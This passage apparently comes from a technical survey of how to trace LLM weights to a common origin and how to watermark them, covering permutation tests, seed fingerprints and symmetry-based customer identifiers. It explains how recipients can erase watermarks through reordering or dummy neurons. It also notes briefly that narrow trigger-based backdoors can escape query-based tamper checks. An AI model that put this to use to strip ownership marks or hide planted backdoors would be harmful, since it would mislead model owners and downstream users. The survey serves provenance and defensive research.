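The test's null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent. Zhu and colleagues write a trained model as θ₁ = A(θ₁⁰), where θ₁⁰ is the random starting weights and A is the whole training process, including the data, their order and the settings. Only the starting weights count as random, so two models whose starting weights were drawn independently satisfy the null hypothesis even if A was the same for both.

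The examiner picks a similarity score, calculates it for θ₁ and θ₂, then shuffles the hidden units of θ₁ at random T times and calculates it again for each copy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that score higher than the original) / (T + 1),

with ties broken at random. If the models are independent, a p-value of 0.05 or less should occur at most 5% of the time.

The proof needs the starting weights to be symmetric, meaning that θ₁⁰ and its reordered version πθ₁⁰ have the same probability distribution for every permutation π, as standard initialization ensures. Training must also be permutation-equivariant, so that reordering the units before training has the same effect as reordering them afterwards:

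A(πθ₁⁰) = πA(θ₁⁰).

SGD and Adam have this property because their update rules don't depend on a unit's position. A method that gave the first unit a higher learning rate than the second would not have it.

Together, these two conditions give

πθ₁ = πA(θ₁⁰) = A(πθ₁⁰),

and the right-hand side has the same distribution as A(θ₁⁰), which is θ₁ itself. Shuffling a finished model is therefore as good as training a new one from a shuffled start, and it costs almost nothing.

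If the null hypothesis is true, θ₂ carries no information about the order of θ₁'s units, so the original θ₁ and its T shuffled copies are exchangeable. The original's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 scores, and it has a k/(T + 1) chance of being one of the k highest. This holds for any similarity score, so a badly chosen score can make the test miss related models but cannot make false matches more likely.

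The proof holds regardless of how the second developer trained θ₂, so a developer who knows how their own model was made can rely on a small p-value without trusting the other developer. A large p-value is less informative, because the second model's units may be in a different order.

Dropout complicates the proof because it switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step. If A includes a fixed list of which units to switch off, training is no longer equivariant. For example, a list that switches off unit 7 at step 100 affects different starting weights once the units have changed places. Zhu and colleagues solve this by treating the list as random too. Dropout chooses units without regard to their position, so although πA(θ₁⁰) and A(πθ₁⁰) are no longer equal, they still have the same distribution, which is all the proof requires. Most developers of large language models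 no longer use dropout.

### Getting below a p-value of 0.01

Zhu and colleagues first used the distance between the two models' weights as the score, with 99 shuffles. Earlier researchers had rejected raw distance as evidence because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Shuffling helps because each pair's distance is compared with the distances for its own shuffled copies. Two models whose weights are all small are close in any order, so their closeness no longer counts as evidence of a shared origin.

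With 99 shuffles, however, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/100, even if the original beats every shuffled copy. That is too weak for searching a large collection, because among 141 unrelated pairs, between one and two would reach 0.01 by chance on average. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ would take about ten billion shuffles.

The researchers therefore chose a score whose distribution under the null hypothesis they could calculate without shuffling. They match the hidden units of the two models by linear assignment, using the cosine similarity of either their W_up rows or their activations. Every matching is equally likely for independent models, whereas in related models each unit should tend to match the one in the same position. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the matching comes to this:

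r = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_h²) / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's.

Suppose units 1 to 5 in one model match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in the other. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only the perfect one and the four that swap two neighbours score at least this high, which gives a p-value of 5/120, or 0.042.

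Counting orders is impossible for thousands of units, so the test calculates

t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

and looks up its probability in Student's t distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. This is an approximation. It gives 0.019 in the five-unit example, less than half the true value, but it becomes accurate for large layers, at least for p-values of ordinary size. Llama 2-7B has 11,008 hidden units per layer, and a correlation of about 0.35 in a single layer already gives a p-value near 10⁻³⁰⁸. The exact exponent of such a number means little.

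Fisher's method then combines the layers. It adds −2 ln p over all L layers and compares the total to a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 give a combined p-value of 0.017, and 32 such layers give about 10⁻¹⁴. The method requires the layers' p-values to be independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that they are, because each layer's units can change places without affecting any other layer.

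### Llama models and the Miqu leak

The main experiment used 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 2-7B: six base models and 15 models derived from them. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and both matching tests gave every related pair a p-value too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic to represent. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2-7B.

| Second model | Related to Llama 2-7B? | Distance, 99 shuffles | Matching by W_up weights | Matching by activations |
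|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is the hardest of these cases. According to Zhu and colleagues, its developers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. HuRef had given Llemma and Llama 2 a low score. Further training can change what a unit computes, but it rarely moves the unit's role to another position.

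The researchers also trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo architecture on the same data, but with different starting weights and a different data order. The tests should find no relation between them, and the shared data did not produce a false match. Across four checkpoints, the W_up p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 and the activation p-values from 0.12 to 0.48.

Zhu and colleagues compared the W_up weights of the leaked model Miqu with those of Llama 2-70B, and the p-value was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two other models of the same shape, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Because the proof covers this test, the result is much stronger evidence of a shared origin than a high similarity score would be.

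Comparing outputs was far less reliable. Although CodeLlama derives from Llama 2, its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the unrelated LLaMA-7B and Amber did. Better black-box tests exist, but they need something else to compare against. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that compares the similarity of two models' outputs with a baseline of unrelated models, so the result depends on which baseline models the examiner chooses.

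*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests that use the order of the training data instead of the order of hidden units. The tests need the developer's record of that order, though a partial record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, may be enough. They are also resource-intensive, because they need either a large amount of text from the suspected model or a set of retrained models.

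### Comparing the gate and up matchings

Reordering hidden units defeats the permutation test, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that does not rely on the original order. It runs both models on the same text and matches the hidden units of their gated feed-forward blocks twice, first by the outputs of W_gate and then by the outputs of W_up. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between the two matchings.

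Suppose a copy has four hidden units in a new order, and the original's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match the copy's units 3, 1, 4 and 2. Compared with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. The Spearman correlation is therefore r = 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0, and the permutation test detects no relation. But matching the units by their gate outputs and by their up outputs gives 3, 1, 4, 2 both times, so the correlation between the two matchings is 1.

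Zhu and colleagues list six transformations. Those that rotate or reorder the residual stream or replace the gains leave every gate and up output unchanged. Reordering the hidden units changes both matchings in the same way. Multiplying W_up by a positive factor does not affect cosine similarity. A negative factor would reverse the sign of every up similarity, so the matching would have to use absolute values, as AWM's does. Changes the list omits, such as reordering the attention heads, also leave the gate and up outputs unchanged.

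The researchers applied the transformations to three models and compared the results with the original Llama 2-7B.

| Transformed model | Permutation test, W_up weights | Permutation test, activations | Gate-and-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.86 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Nous-Hermes | 0.77 | 0.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

HuRef failed on this same kind of copy. The gate-and-up test also gave extremely small values for all 69 related pairs in the main experiment.

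This test has not been proven valid. In the permutation test, shuffling one model's units destroys any agreement with the other model's order, which shows what chance alone would produce. Here, shuffling moves the gate and up matchings together, so any agreement between them remains. If two independent models had learned some of the same units, both matchings would correctly pair those units, and the test would wrongly indicate that the models are related.

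If the two matchings agreed on just 1% of the 11,008 units in each layer and were random elsewhere, the correlation would be about 0.01 per layer, and the combined value over 32 layers would usually fall well below 0.001. The values for the 141 unrelated pairs were instead spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. Independent models of this kind therefore seem to share very few units closely enough for the two matchings to agree on them.

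However, those 141 pairs come from six base models, which can be paired in only 15 ways, so they amount to far fewer than 141 independent checks. The two OLMo models had values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at successive checkpoints. One value as low as 0.03 is not surprising among so many comparisons. An examiner can treat a value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ as strong evidence, but a value of 0.001 does not necessarily mean a false-match rate of one in a thousand.

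### Retrained and copied layers

Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat the test by replacing parts of a derived model. They removed one feed-forward block from Vicuna and trained a new block, with twice as many hidden units, from random weights to give the same outputs on random inputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, then compared each new block with the corresponding one in Llama 2. The p-values ranged from 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 10⁻⁶¹⁴ for 31 of the layers. For the remaining layer, layer 31, the new block imitated the old one poorly, and the p-value was about 10⁻²⁶.

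This suggests that a block's function largely determines its hidden units, apart from their order and scale. It also means that a positive result doesn't prove that one model inherited weights directly from the other. The new blocks started from random weights and match Llama 2's because they learned to imitate blocks descended from Llama 2's.

The same idea extends the test to models without gates, such as GPT-2. The researchers trained a gated block to imitate the first feed-forward block of each model and compared the two imitations. The p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

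An examiner can also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. Meta says it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to create the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B, cutting the number of layers from 32 to 28 and the hidden units in each feed-forward block from 14,336 to 8,192. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two models, they counted a pair of layers as matching if its p-value was below 0.0001. With 32 × 28 = 896 comparisons, even one match by chance would be unlikely.

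Each of the smaller model's 28 layers matched a different layer of the larger one, in the same order. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11. In the first layer, the units that Meta kept were spread across the full range of 14,336 positions.

Other pruned models gave similarly clear results. Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B matched all 32 layers of Llama 2-7B, and 23 of the 24 layers in Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B also matched. The 16 layers of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B matched the first 15 layers and the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

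The permutation test can also check individual parts of a model for copying. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that takes some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In the first block, the test gave p-values of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the query matrices and 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrices, but 0.52 for W_gate and 0.72 for W_up. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models probably share some attention matrices and the embedding table. The attention p-values are less reliable than those for hidden units, because rotary encoding does not treat all query and key coordinates alike.

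### Traces of the random seed

Developers usually draw a model's starting weights with a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to detect the starting weights from how a trained model responds to meaningless input.

The method in *SeedPrints*, a 2025 preprint, relies on a property of untrained models. When a Llama-style model with random weights received 10,000 sequences of random tokens, about 20% of the vocabulary accounted for the top prediction in 80% of the sequences. Models with other seeds were biased towards other tokens. Training overwrites most of this pattern. The correlation between a trained model's token biases and those of its starting weights was only about 0.006, but it was still above the level expected by chance.

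The method feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings, so that neither can reproduce memorised text. It keeps the outputs that are among the lowest-scoring on average in both models. For each of these outputs, it measures whether the two models' scores put the sequences in a similar order. It then tests whether these correlations are higher than those between sets of random numbers, and counts a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

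Tong and colleagues chose the lowest outputs because training constantly pushes down the scores of wrong tokens, which makes the lowest scores more stable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a version that uses the most preferred outputs instead.

The method was tested on small models trained from four seeds on the same data, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. Using final hidden vectors, it matched every Llama-style model to its own starting weights, with p-values from 0.003 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. It matched no model to the starting weights of another seed, although some p-values were as low as 0.03. Four older fingerprinting methods, with a threshold of 0.8, failed to link any Llama-style model to its own starting weights.

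The researchers then continued training the models on computer code, which is very different from the web text the models had learned from. The table shows the older methods' scores for a descendant of the base model and for an unrelated model that received the same further training.

| Method | Llama-style, descendant | Llama-style, unrelated | Qwen-style, descendant | Qwen-style, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
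| Cosine similarity of all weights | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| HuRef | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| REEF | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviations by layer | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

SeedPrints classified all four cases correctly. The older methods all missed the Llama-style descendant, but two of them classified the Qwen-style models correctly. In the Llama-style test, cosine similarity and HuRef still scored the descendant clearly higher than the unrelated model, so part of the failure comes from the fixed threshold.

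In the conference version, Tong and colleagues conclude more generally that existing fingerprints are unreliable across large-scale pretraining. They warn that tests on fine-tuned models are easier and may give "a false sense of safety". Their results support the conclusion about unreliability for the methods they compared, but the preprint's baselines did not include Zhu and colleagues' tests, which also look for traces of the starting weights.

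On ordinary derived models, SeedPrints has no clear advantage. Across 58 models, its AUC was 0.992, compared with 0.994 for HuRef and 0.995 for the standard-deviation method. For CodeLlama and Llama 2, SeedPrints gave a p-value of 0.002, while the permutation test gave one below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

SeedPrints also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. It gives both models the same random vectors, so a reordered or rotated copy effectively gets different inputs from the original and responds differently. Using random tokens as inputs and comparing only the final token scores would avoid this, because symmetries change neither. The p-values are also inexact. In the continued-training experiments, two of the four unrelated pairs had p-values of at least 0.99 when the method used token scores, which would be very unusual if random numbers correctly represented independent models. The error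 made a false match less likely in these cases, but it might not in others.

A model's random start also affects the text it writes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data can be told apart by their text, even if they differ only in their random seeds. This can help identify which of several known models wrote a passage, which is a different task from showing that two models share starting weights.

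### What a shared origin leaves open

None of these tests shows who copied whom. Swapping the two models barely changes the evidence, and two fine-tunes of one base look related even if neither developer saw the other's work. Related models are usually siblings or more distant relatives rather than parent and child. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 21 models were derived from others, so if each had one direct parent, only 15 of the 69 related pairs were parent and child. The researchers leave reconstructing a full family tree to future work. For now, an examiner has to establish who copied whom from other evidence, such as release dates and training records.

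SeedPrints can match two models that share only a seed, even before any training. A match therefore does not show that one developer used a model that another had paid to train. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status.

A shared origin does not show that anyone broke a licence. Llama 2's licence allows people to build on the model under certain conditions, so after tracing Miqu to Llama 2, an examiner would still need to know which terms applied and whether Mistral had met them.

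The permutation test cannot detect distillation. Suppose a student model starts from its own random weights and learns only from a teacher's outputs. Shuffling the teacher's units leaves its outputs unchanged and would have produced the same student, so the student contains no information about the order of those units. The p-value is therefore no more likely to be small than it is for two unrelated models.

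The gate-and-up test has no such guarantee, since it linked retrained blocks to the blocks they were trained to imitate. But those retrained blocks were trained on the exact numerical outputs of a single layer, and text written by a teacher model contains much less information about the teacher's internal units. The experiment therefore does not show that the test would detect ordinary distillation.

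Tong and colleagues report perfect detection of "distillation", but one of their examples is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. SeedPrints linked that model to Qwen, which supplied its starting weights, and not to its teacher.

In a dispute, the accuser's file must also be trustworthy. The proof assumes that the order of θ₁'s units came from training, but someone who has both models could reorder one's units to match similar units in the other. Even independent models have units similar enough for this, and the permutation test would then give a very small p-value for models with separate origins. An accuser can rule this out by showing that the file existed before the other model became available, for example with a dated public record of its hash.

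## Watermarks that symmetries erase and watermarks made from symmetries

The tests for a shared origin rely on traces that training happens to leave. A developer can instead plant a watermark in advance, with a message that can name the owner or a particular customer. Reordering a model's units scrambles any message that the owner reads from fixed positions in the weights. But the order of the units can also be the message, because the owner can choose it without changing what the model does.

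### A message read from fixed positions

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed was the first watermark for neural networks. It marks one convolutional layer of an image network. Each unit in such a layer, called a filter, applies a small grid of weights to every output of the previous layer. The owner averages the weights over all the filters, which leaves a list w with one entry for each grid position and input. A secret key matrix X has one row per bit of the message, and bit j is

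bⱼ = 1 if Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

To write the message, the owner trains the network with an extra penalty that pushes each sum towards the right sign. Editing the weights of a finished network is simpler but lowers accuracy. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote a 256-bit message into 576 averaged weights of a wide residual network, a type of image classifier. With a key of random numbers, the network had an error of 7.97% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network. The message survived fine-tuning, and every bit was still correct after the researchers pruned 65% of the weights.

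Uchida and colleagues averaged over the filters so that their order would not matter, but the previous layer's order still matters because each entry of w belongs to one particular input. The small network from earlier sections has the same problem. Its second layer has only one output unit, so averaging changes nothing and w is the outgoing weights, (2, 5). Suppose the key has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1).

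| Version | w | First sum | Second sum | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 5) | −1 | 3 | 01 |
| Units swapped | (5, 2) | 8 | −3 | 10 |
| Second unit rescaled by 10 | (2, 0.5) | 3.5 | −1.5 | 10 |

All three versions compute the same function, but both bits are wrong in the second and third. With a long random key, each bit read from a reordered copy has about a 50% chance of being correct, so the owner of a 256-bit message would expect about 128 bits to match, the same as for an unrelated model.

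### Restoring the order of the units

Reordering units hides the message without destroying it, so an owner who can restore the order can read it again. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, restore the order with specially made trigger images. The owner assigns each unit in the marked layer a code of 160 binary digits, then optimises 160 images so that each unit outputs about 0 or about 2.5 on each image, according to its code. Reordering earlier layers does not change a unit's output, so the owner can run the images through a suspected copy, read each unit's code and put the units back in their original order. In a layer of 128 units, the codes differ enough to tolerate 64 wrong digits per code.

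Ordinary images cannot replace the triggers. In a shuffled layer of 128 units, codes derived from training images placed only 1.0% of the units correctly, barely better than guessing, while codes from the optimised triggers placed 98.4% correctly.

Li and colleagues tested alignment on two image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with three datasets and four watermarking schemes, including that of Uchida and colleagues. Reordering the units made every verification fail. For ResNet-18, alignment raised the success rate from 0% to between 95% and 99%, depending on the scheme. The better of two kinds of trigger gave success rates of 75–90% when the copy had also been fine-tuned and 74–84% when it had also been pruned. Rescaling a unit changes its output, which can corrupt its code, so the researchers suggest normalising the weights before alignment.

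### Adding units that leave the function unchanged

Alignment assumes that the copy has the same number of units as the original. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) showed that watermark readers also fail when the copy has more. The attack adds "dummy neurons", groups of units that leave the network's output the same for every input. Either the group's contributions to the next layer cancel, or its members share the contribution of an existing unit. Adding them disrupts a watermark reader in much the same way as a parameter symmetry does, although it is not one, because the new network has more weights.

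The study covered nine published schemes. Five read their message from the weights, two read it from activations, and two use "passports", which are secret inputs to special layers. The test models included image classifiers, an image generator and a captioning model. For several schemes, the message could not be extracted because the marked layer no longer had the size that the key required. Yan and colleagues then adjusted the sizes to force a reading, and roughly half the bits were wrong. The error rate was 57.6% for a weight-based scheme on ResNet-18 and 47.6% for DeepSigns, an activation-based scheme, on a wide residual network. The models worked as well as before.

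Yan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that removed all the added units, using full knowledge of how they were made. But 52–62% of the message's bits were still wrong, because the algorithm could not tell how the remaining weights had originally been scaled. An owner who also had the original model could use it to recover the order and scale of the weights, and then the message.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, reply that added units always leave a structure that a defender can find. The network's function stays the same only if the added contributions balance out in every later layer that receives them. Their recovery method, CANON, runs the altered network on a set of test inputs and groups units that are active on the same inputs with outputs in a fixed proportion. It then combines each group's outgoing weights.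 If the total is close to zero in every later layer, CANON deletes the group. Otherwise, it merges the group into one unit. Where two branches of the network meet, it makes matching corrections to both.

Jiang and colleagues tested the same nine schemes on four image networks (ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet) with five patterns of added units, for a total of 180 combinations. They report successful recovery in all of them with no loss of accuracy. Recovery typically took about ten seconds. When they ran CANON on unaltered, marked ResNet-18 networks, it removed nothing.

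The 100% success rate depends on having the original model. The verifier first checks whether the recovered weights match a clean reference copy, apart from order and scale. If they do, it reads the watermark as it would from the reference. Jiang and colleagues report that without this step, only 33–61% of the bits were correct for eight of the nine schemes, no better than chance. For the ninth, RIGA, 90–99% were correct.

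The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. CANON can find and remove added units without the original model, but for most schemes the owner still needs the original to read the message. An owner who can match a copy to the original in this way has strong evidence of a shared origin before reading any watermark, though the message can still help show who owned the original.

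Jiang and colleagues trained all their networks on MNIST, reasoning that recovery depends more on a network's structure than on its data. A more serious limitation is that CANON does not carry its corrections across attention or LayerNorm, so the results do not extend to transformers.

### A different copy for each customer

Fernandez and colleagues use symmetries to watermark a model. A developer gives every customer a functionally equivalent copy in different coordinates and records who received which. If a copy later appears in public, its coordinates identify the customer. The method needs no training. Applying each type of symmetry took less than eight seconds for a Llama model with 7 billion weights and less than two minutes for one with 70 billion.

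To turn permutations into a message, the developer draws up a list of allowed permutations for each place in the model where units can change order. A list of 16 permutations encodes 4 bits, since 16 = 2⁴. In the researchers' example, the model has 32 layers, and the developer chooses two permutations per layer, one for the attention block and one for the feed-forward block. The identifier then has

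2 × 32 × 4 = 256 bits,

which allows 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, different copies. Reading the identifier does not require a search through all of them, because the developer can read each of the 64 places separately. At each place, the developer applies the 16 allowed permutations to the original weights and picks the result closest to the suspected copy. That takes only 64 × 16 = 1,024 comparisons.

In the experiments, each list had 256 entries, so every choice encoded one byte. The table shows the percentage of bytes that the researchers recovered after altering the marked models. They used a fast method that compares only 100 rows of each matrix. The figures in brackets come from comparing the full matrices, which takes about 20 minutes.

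| Symmetry used | Length of identifier | Random noise | 3-bit quantization | Half the weights pruned | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 64 bytes | 51.4 (99.6) | 72.0 (100) | 100 | 100 |
| Query-key rotations | 32 bytes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaling of gains | 64 bytes | 100 | 98.1 (100) | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 160 bytes | 60.8 (99.8) | 70.0 (99.4) | 100 | 100 |

The fine-tuning results come from one model per row, and the others are averages over 100 marked copies. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, while typical weights in a model of this width are a few hundredths. This much noise would make the model useless but leave most of its identifier readable.

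The developer does not need to recover every byte, because the chance that eight or more bytes of a random 64-byte message match a given identifier is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 100 customers, the chance of such a match with any of them is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. These figures cover only accidental matches, not deliberate changes to the coordinates.

### What a knowledgeable recipient can erase

The identifier does not affect the model's output, so the developer can add it, and a recipient can overwrite it, without degrading the model. Suppose the developer supplies the copy g·θ, where the permutation g identifies the customer, and the recipient applies another permutation h. The weights are now hg·θ, and the developer can recover at most the combined permutation hg. If h is equally likely to be any permutation, so is hg, whatever g was. The weights therefore contain no information about the customer,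 just as a message encrypted with a random one-time key reveals nothing to someone without the key.

Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The developer could still show that the model is an unauthorised copy, but could not identify who leaked it. They recommend combining several kinds of symmetry so that a recipient who overwrites one leaves the others intact. This only helps against recipients who do not know every kind in use.

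A better choice of symmetries can't solve the problem. An identifier that survives every symmetry must be the same for all the weights in an orbit, so customers with different identifiers need weights from different orbits. If the symmetry group is complete, weights from different orbits compute different functions, so these identifiers must change what the model computes, at least slightly. The developer then has to choose between keeping the copies exactly equivalent and protecting the identifiers from a knowledgeable recipient.

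An erasable identifier can still be useful, because many leaks involve no attempt at concealment. If an employee who didn't know about the method uploaded the company's copy, perhaps after quantizing it, the identifier would still be readable. The same capacity can also carry unauthorised data, which is the subject of *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Preventing false accusations

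In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (2025), Luan, Wei and colleagues criticised the original scheme because a recipient who alters an identifier might turn it into another customer's. If two valid identifiers differ in only one place, a single permutation could change one into the other and incriminate an innocent customer. They argued this from the design and did not test it on the original scheme.

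The severity of the problem depends on how the developer assigns identifiers. Consecutive numbers would be a poor choice because many differ in only one place. If a developer drew 100 identifiers of 64 bytes at random, any two would almost certainly differ in at least 60 bytes. No assignment can protect a customer whose copy someone else has obtained, because that copy already carries the customer's identifier.

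Luan and colleagues convert each identifier into a longer sequence with a Reed–Solomon code, a standard method of adding redundancy so that a receiver can correct errors. Each symbol of the sequence selects one permutation. If a message of k symbols becomes a sequence of n, the code can recover it as long as

2E + S ≤ n − k,

where S is the number of symbols the developer knows to be damaged and E is the number of wrong symbols that look valid. Llama 2-7B has 65 places for a permutation, two in each layer and one for the embedding coordinates. The researchers set k = 1, which in effect stores the whole identifier in every place, disguised by a different secret factor each time. One undamaged place out of 65 is then enough to name the customer, provided the developer can recognise the other 64 as damaged.

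The developer usually can, because very few permutations are valid. The 32 heads in a layer of Llama 2-7B have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, and only 2²⁴ (about 17 million) of them represent a symbol, so a random order has about a 6 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of being valid.

To test removal and forgery, Luan and colleagues applied random permutations to marked copies of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, with two million attempts of each kind per model. When they replaced as many permutations as the code can correct, 32 of 33 in the smaller model and 54 of 57 in the larger, they recovered the identifier every time. When they replaced all of them, they never recovered a valid identifier, true or false. The code therefore makes false accusations unlikely, but someone who replaces every permutation can still avoid identification.

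The absence of forgeries is less impressive for the smaller model than it sounds. Its attention heads come in eight groups of four, so each layer has only about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ possible orders, of which 17 million are valid. With 16 such layers, random overwriting should produce a valid-looking identifier about once in 17 million attempts, so two million attempts would usually produce none. Even if one did appear, it would probably belong to nobody unless the developer had issued millions of copies.

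The marks withstood ordinary changes well. Luan and colleagues put six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights through 13 treatments, including 2-bit quantization, 70% pruning and fine-tuning on 100 million tokens. They recovered every permutation in 77 of the 78 cases and lost one in the other, which the code corrected. Finding the permutations by linear assignment took 34 seconds for Llama 2-7B, compared with 423 seconds for the earlier search through a list.

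They also recovered every permutation after changing the gains and rotating the query-key coordinates. They cancelled the effect of the gains by normalising the rows, and avoided the query-key rotations by reading the order of the heads from W_V. However, they did not correct for invertible value-output changes, which alter W_V, or for rotations of the residual stream. Comparing each head's value-output product would handle the value-output changes, but the developer would have to estimate any rotation of the residual stream before reading the permutations.

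### A watermark tied to an invariant

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, also object that customers can easily erase identifiers made from symmetries. Their own scheme does not keep the watermarked model exactly equivalent to the original. It writes the identifier into the embedding table, where each row belongs to a particular token, so no symmetry can reorder the rows.

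The scheme starts from the query-key product, which changes of basis inside the heads do not affect. From this product and the embeddings of some chosen tokens, the developer calculates a table A. The developer then picks 50 other tokens at random and recalculates between 5 and 20 numbers in each one's embedding. These numbers are the solution to a set of linear equations,

A Mᵀ = 0,

in which the rows of M are versions of the token's embedding with the coordinates shuffled according to the customer's secret key. The developer scales the solution to make it resemble ordinary weights and writes it into the model.

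To read the watermark, the developer recalculates A from the suspected copy and computes the same product with the secret key and with many random shuffles. A token counts as a match if the secret key's result is among the 20% closest to zero. In one setting, the developer accepts the watermark if at least 30 of the 50 tokens match. A wrong key has a 20% chance of matching each token, so it would reach 30 matches about 7 times in 10 billion. With 100,000 customers, the chance that at least one wrong key passes is 0.007%. This calculation treats the 50 tokens as independent, although their results all depend on the same model's attention weights.

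Guo and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama 3-8B, Phi-3-4B and Gemma-2B. They detected every watermark in the unaltered models, and the average benchmark score of Llama 3-8B barely changed. After fine-tuning, about 80% of the tokens still matched in the stronger models and about 70% in Gemma. Detection remained at 100% after 4-bit quantization, except in Gemma with the version of the scheme designed for many customers, where it fell to 84%. Detection stayed close to 100% with 10% of the weights pruned. Heavier pruning reduced both detection and the models' accuracy.

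The watermark still depends partly on coordinates. Reordering the residual stream reorders the entries of every embedding, so the developer must first restore their order by comparing the copy with the original model. Guo and colleagues do this with cosine similarity, much as AWM does, so their method has the same difficulty with a general rotation of the stream. The developer might be able to estimate the rotation from the embeddings, but the published procedure does not do this.

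Customers might also average their copies to weaken the identifiers, which is possible here because all the copies share the same coordinates. The version for many customers therefore adds noise elsewhere in the embedding table to hide the marked positions. In one setting for Llama 3-8B, Guo and colleagues could still identify every customer involved when up to eight averaged their copies, but this limit varied with the settings.

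Someone could also add a second watermark and claim to be the owner, or subtract a made-up watermark from a copy and present the result as the original. Guo and colleagues argue that the true owner's watermark would remain detectable in both files. They say the true owner could then settle the dispute by producing an original with no watermark and a copy with only one, which a false claimant could not do.

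## Detecting tampering and fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a model usually knows which model it should be and wants to check whether anyone has altered it. A cryptographic hash detects every change to the file, including harmless ones. An examiner who wants to ignore symmetries can instead convert the downloaded model and the original to a canonical form, a standard arrangement of the weights that is the same for every copy related by those symmetries. Query-based tests don't need access to the weights, but they can detect a change only if it affects the answers to the tester's prompts.

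The table compares these checks on four changes to a released model. A narrow backdoor is a planted change that alters the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a rare trigger.

| Change | Does the hash change? | Does the canonical form change? | Do query-based tests detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of hidden units | yes | no | no, apart from rounding effects |
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes | usually |
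| Quantization | yes | yes | often, but less reliably if it is mild |
| Narrow backdoor | yes | yes | only if a prompt contains the trigger or the change has side effects |

A canonical form keeps everything about the weights except what the symmetries can change. Most invariants keep much less, so they can miss tampering. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which was made by training Llama 3.1 further, had almost identical spectra, with α near 2.85 for both. This stability helps an examiner trace a model's origin, but makes α a poor test for fine-tuning.

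### Hashes and signatures

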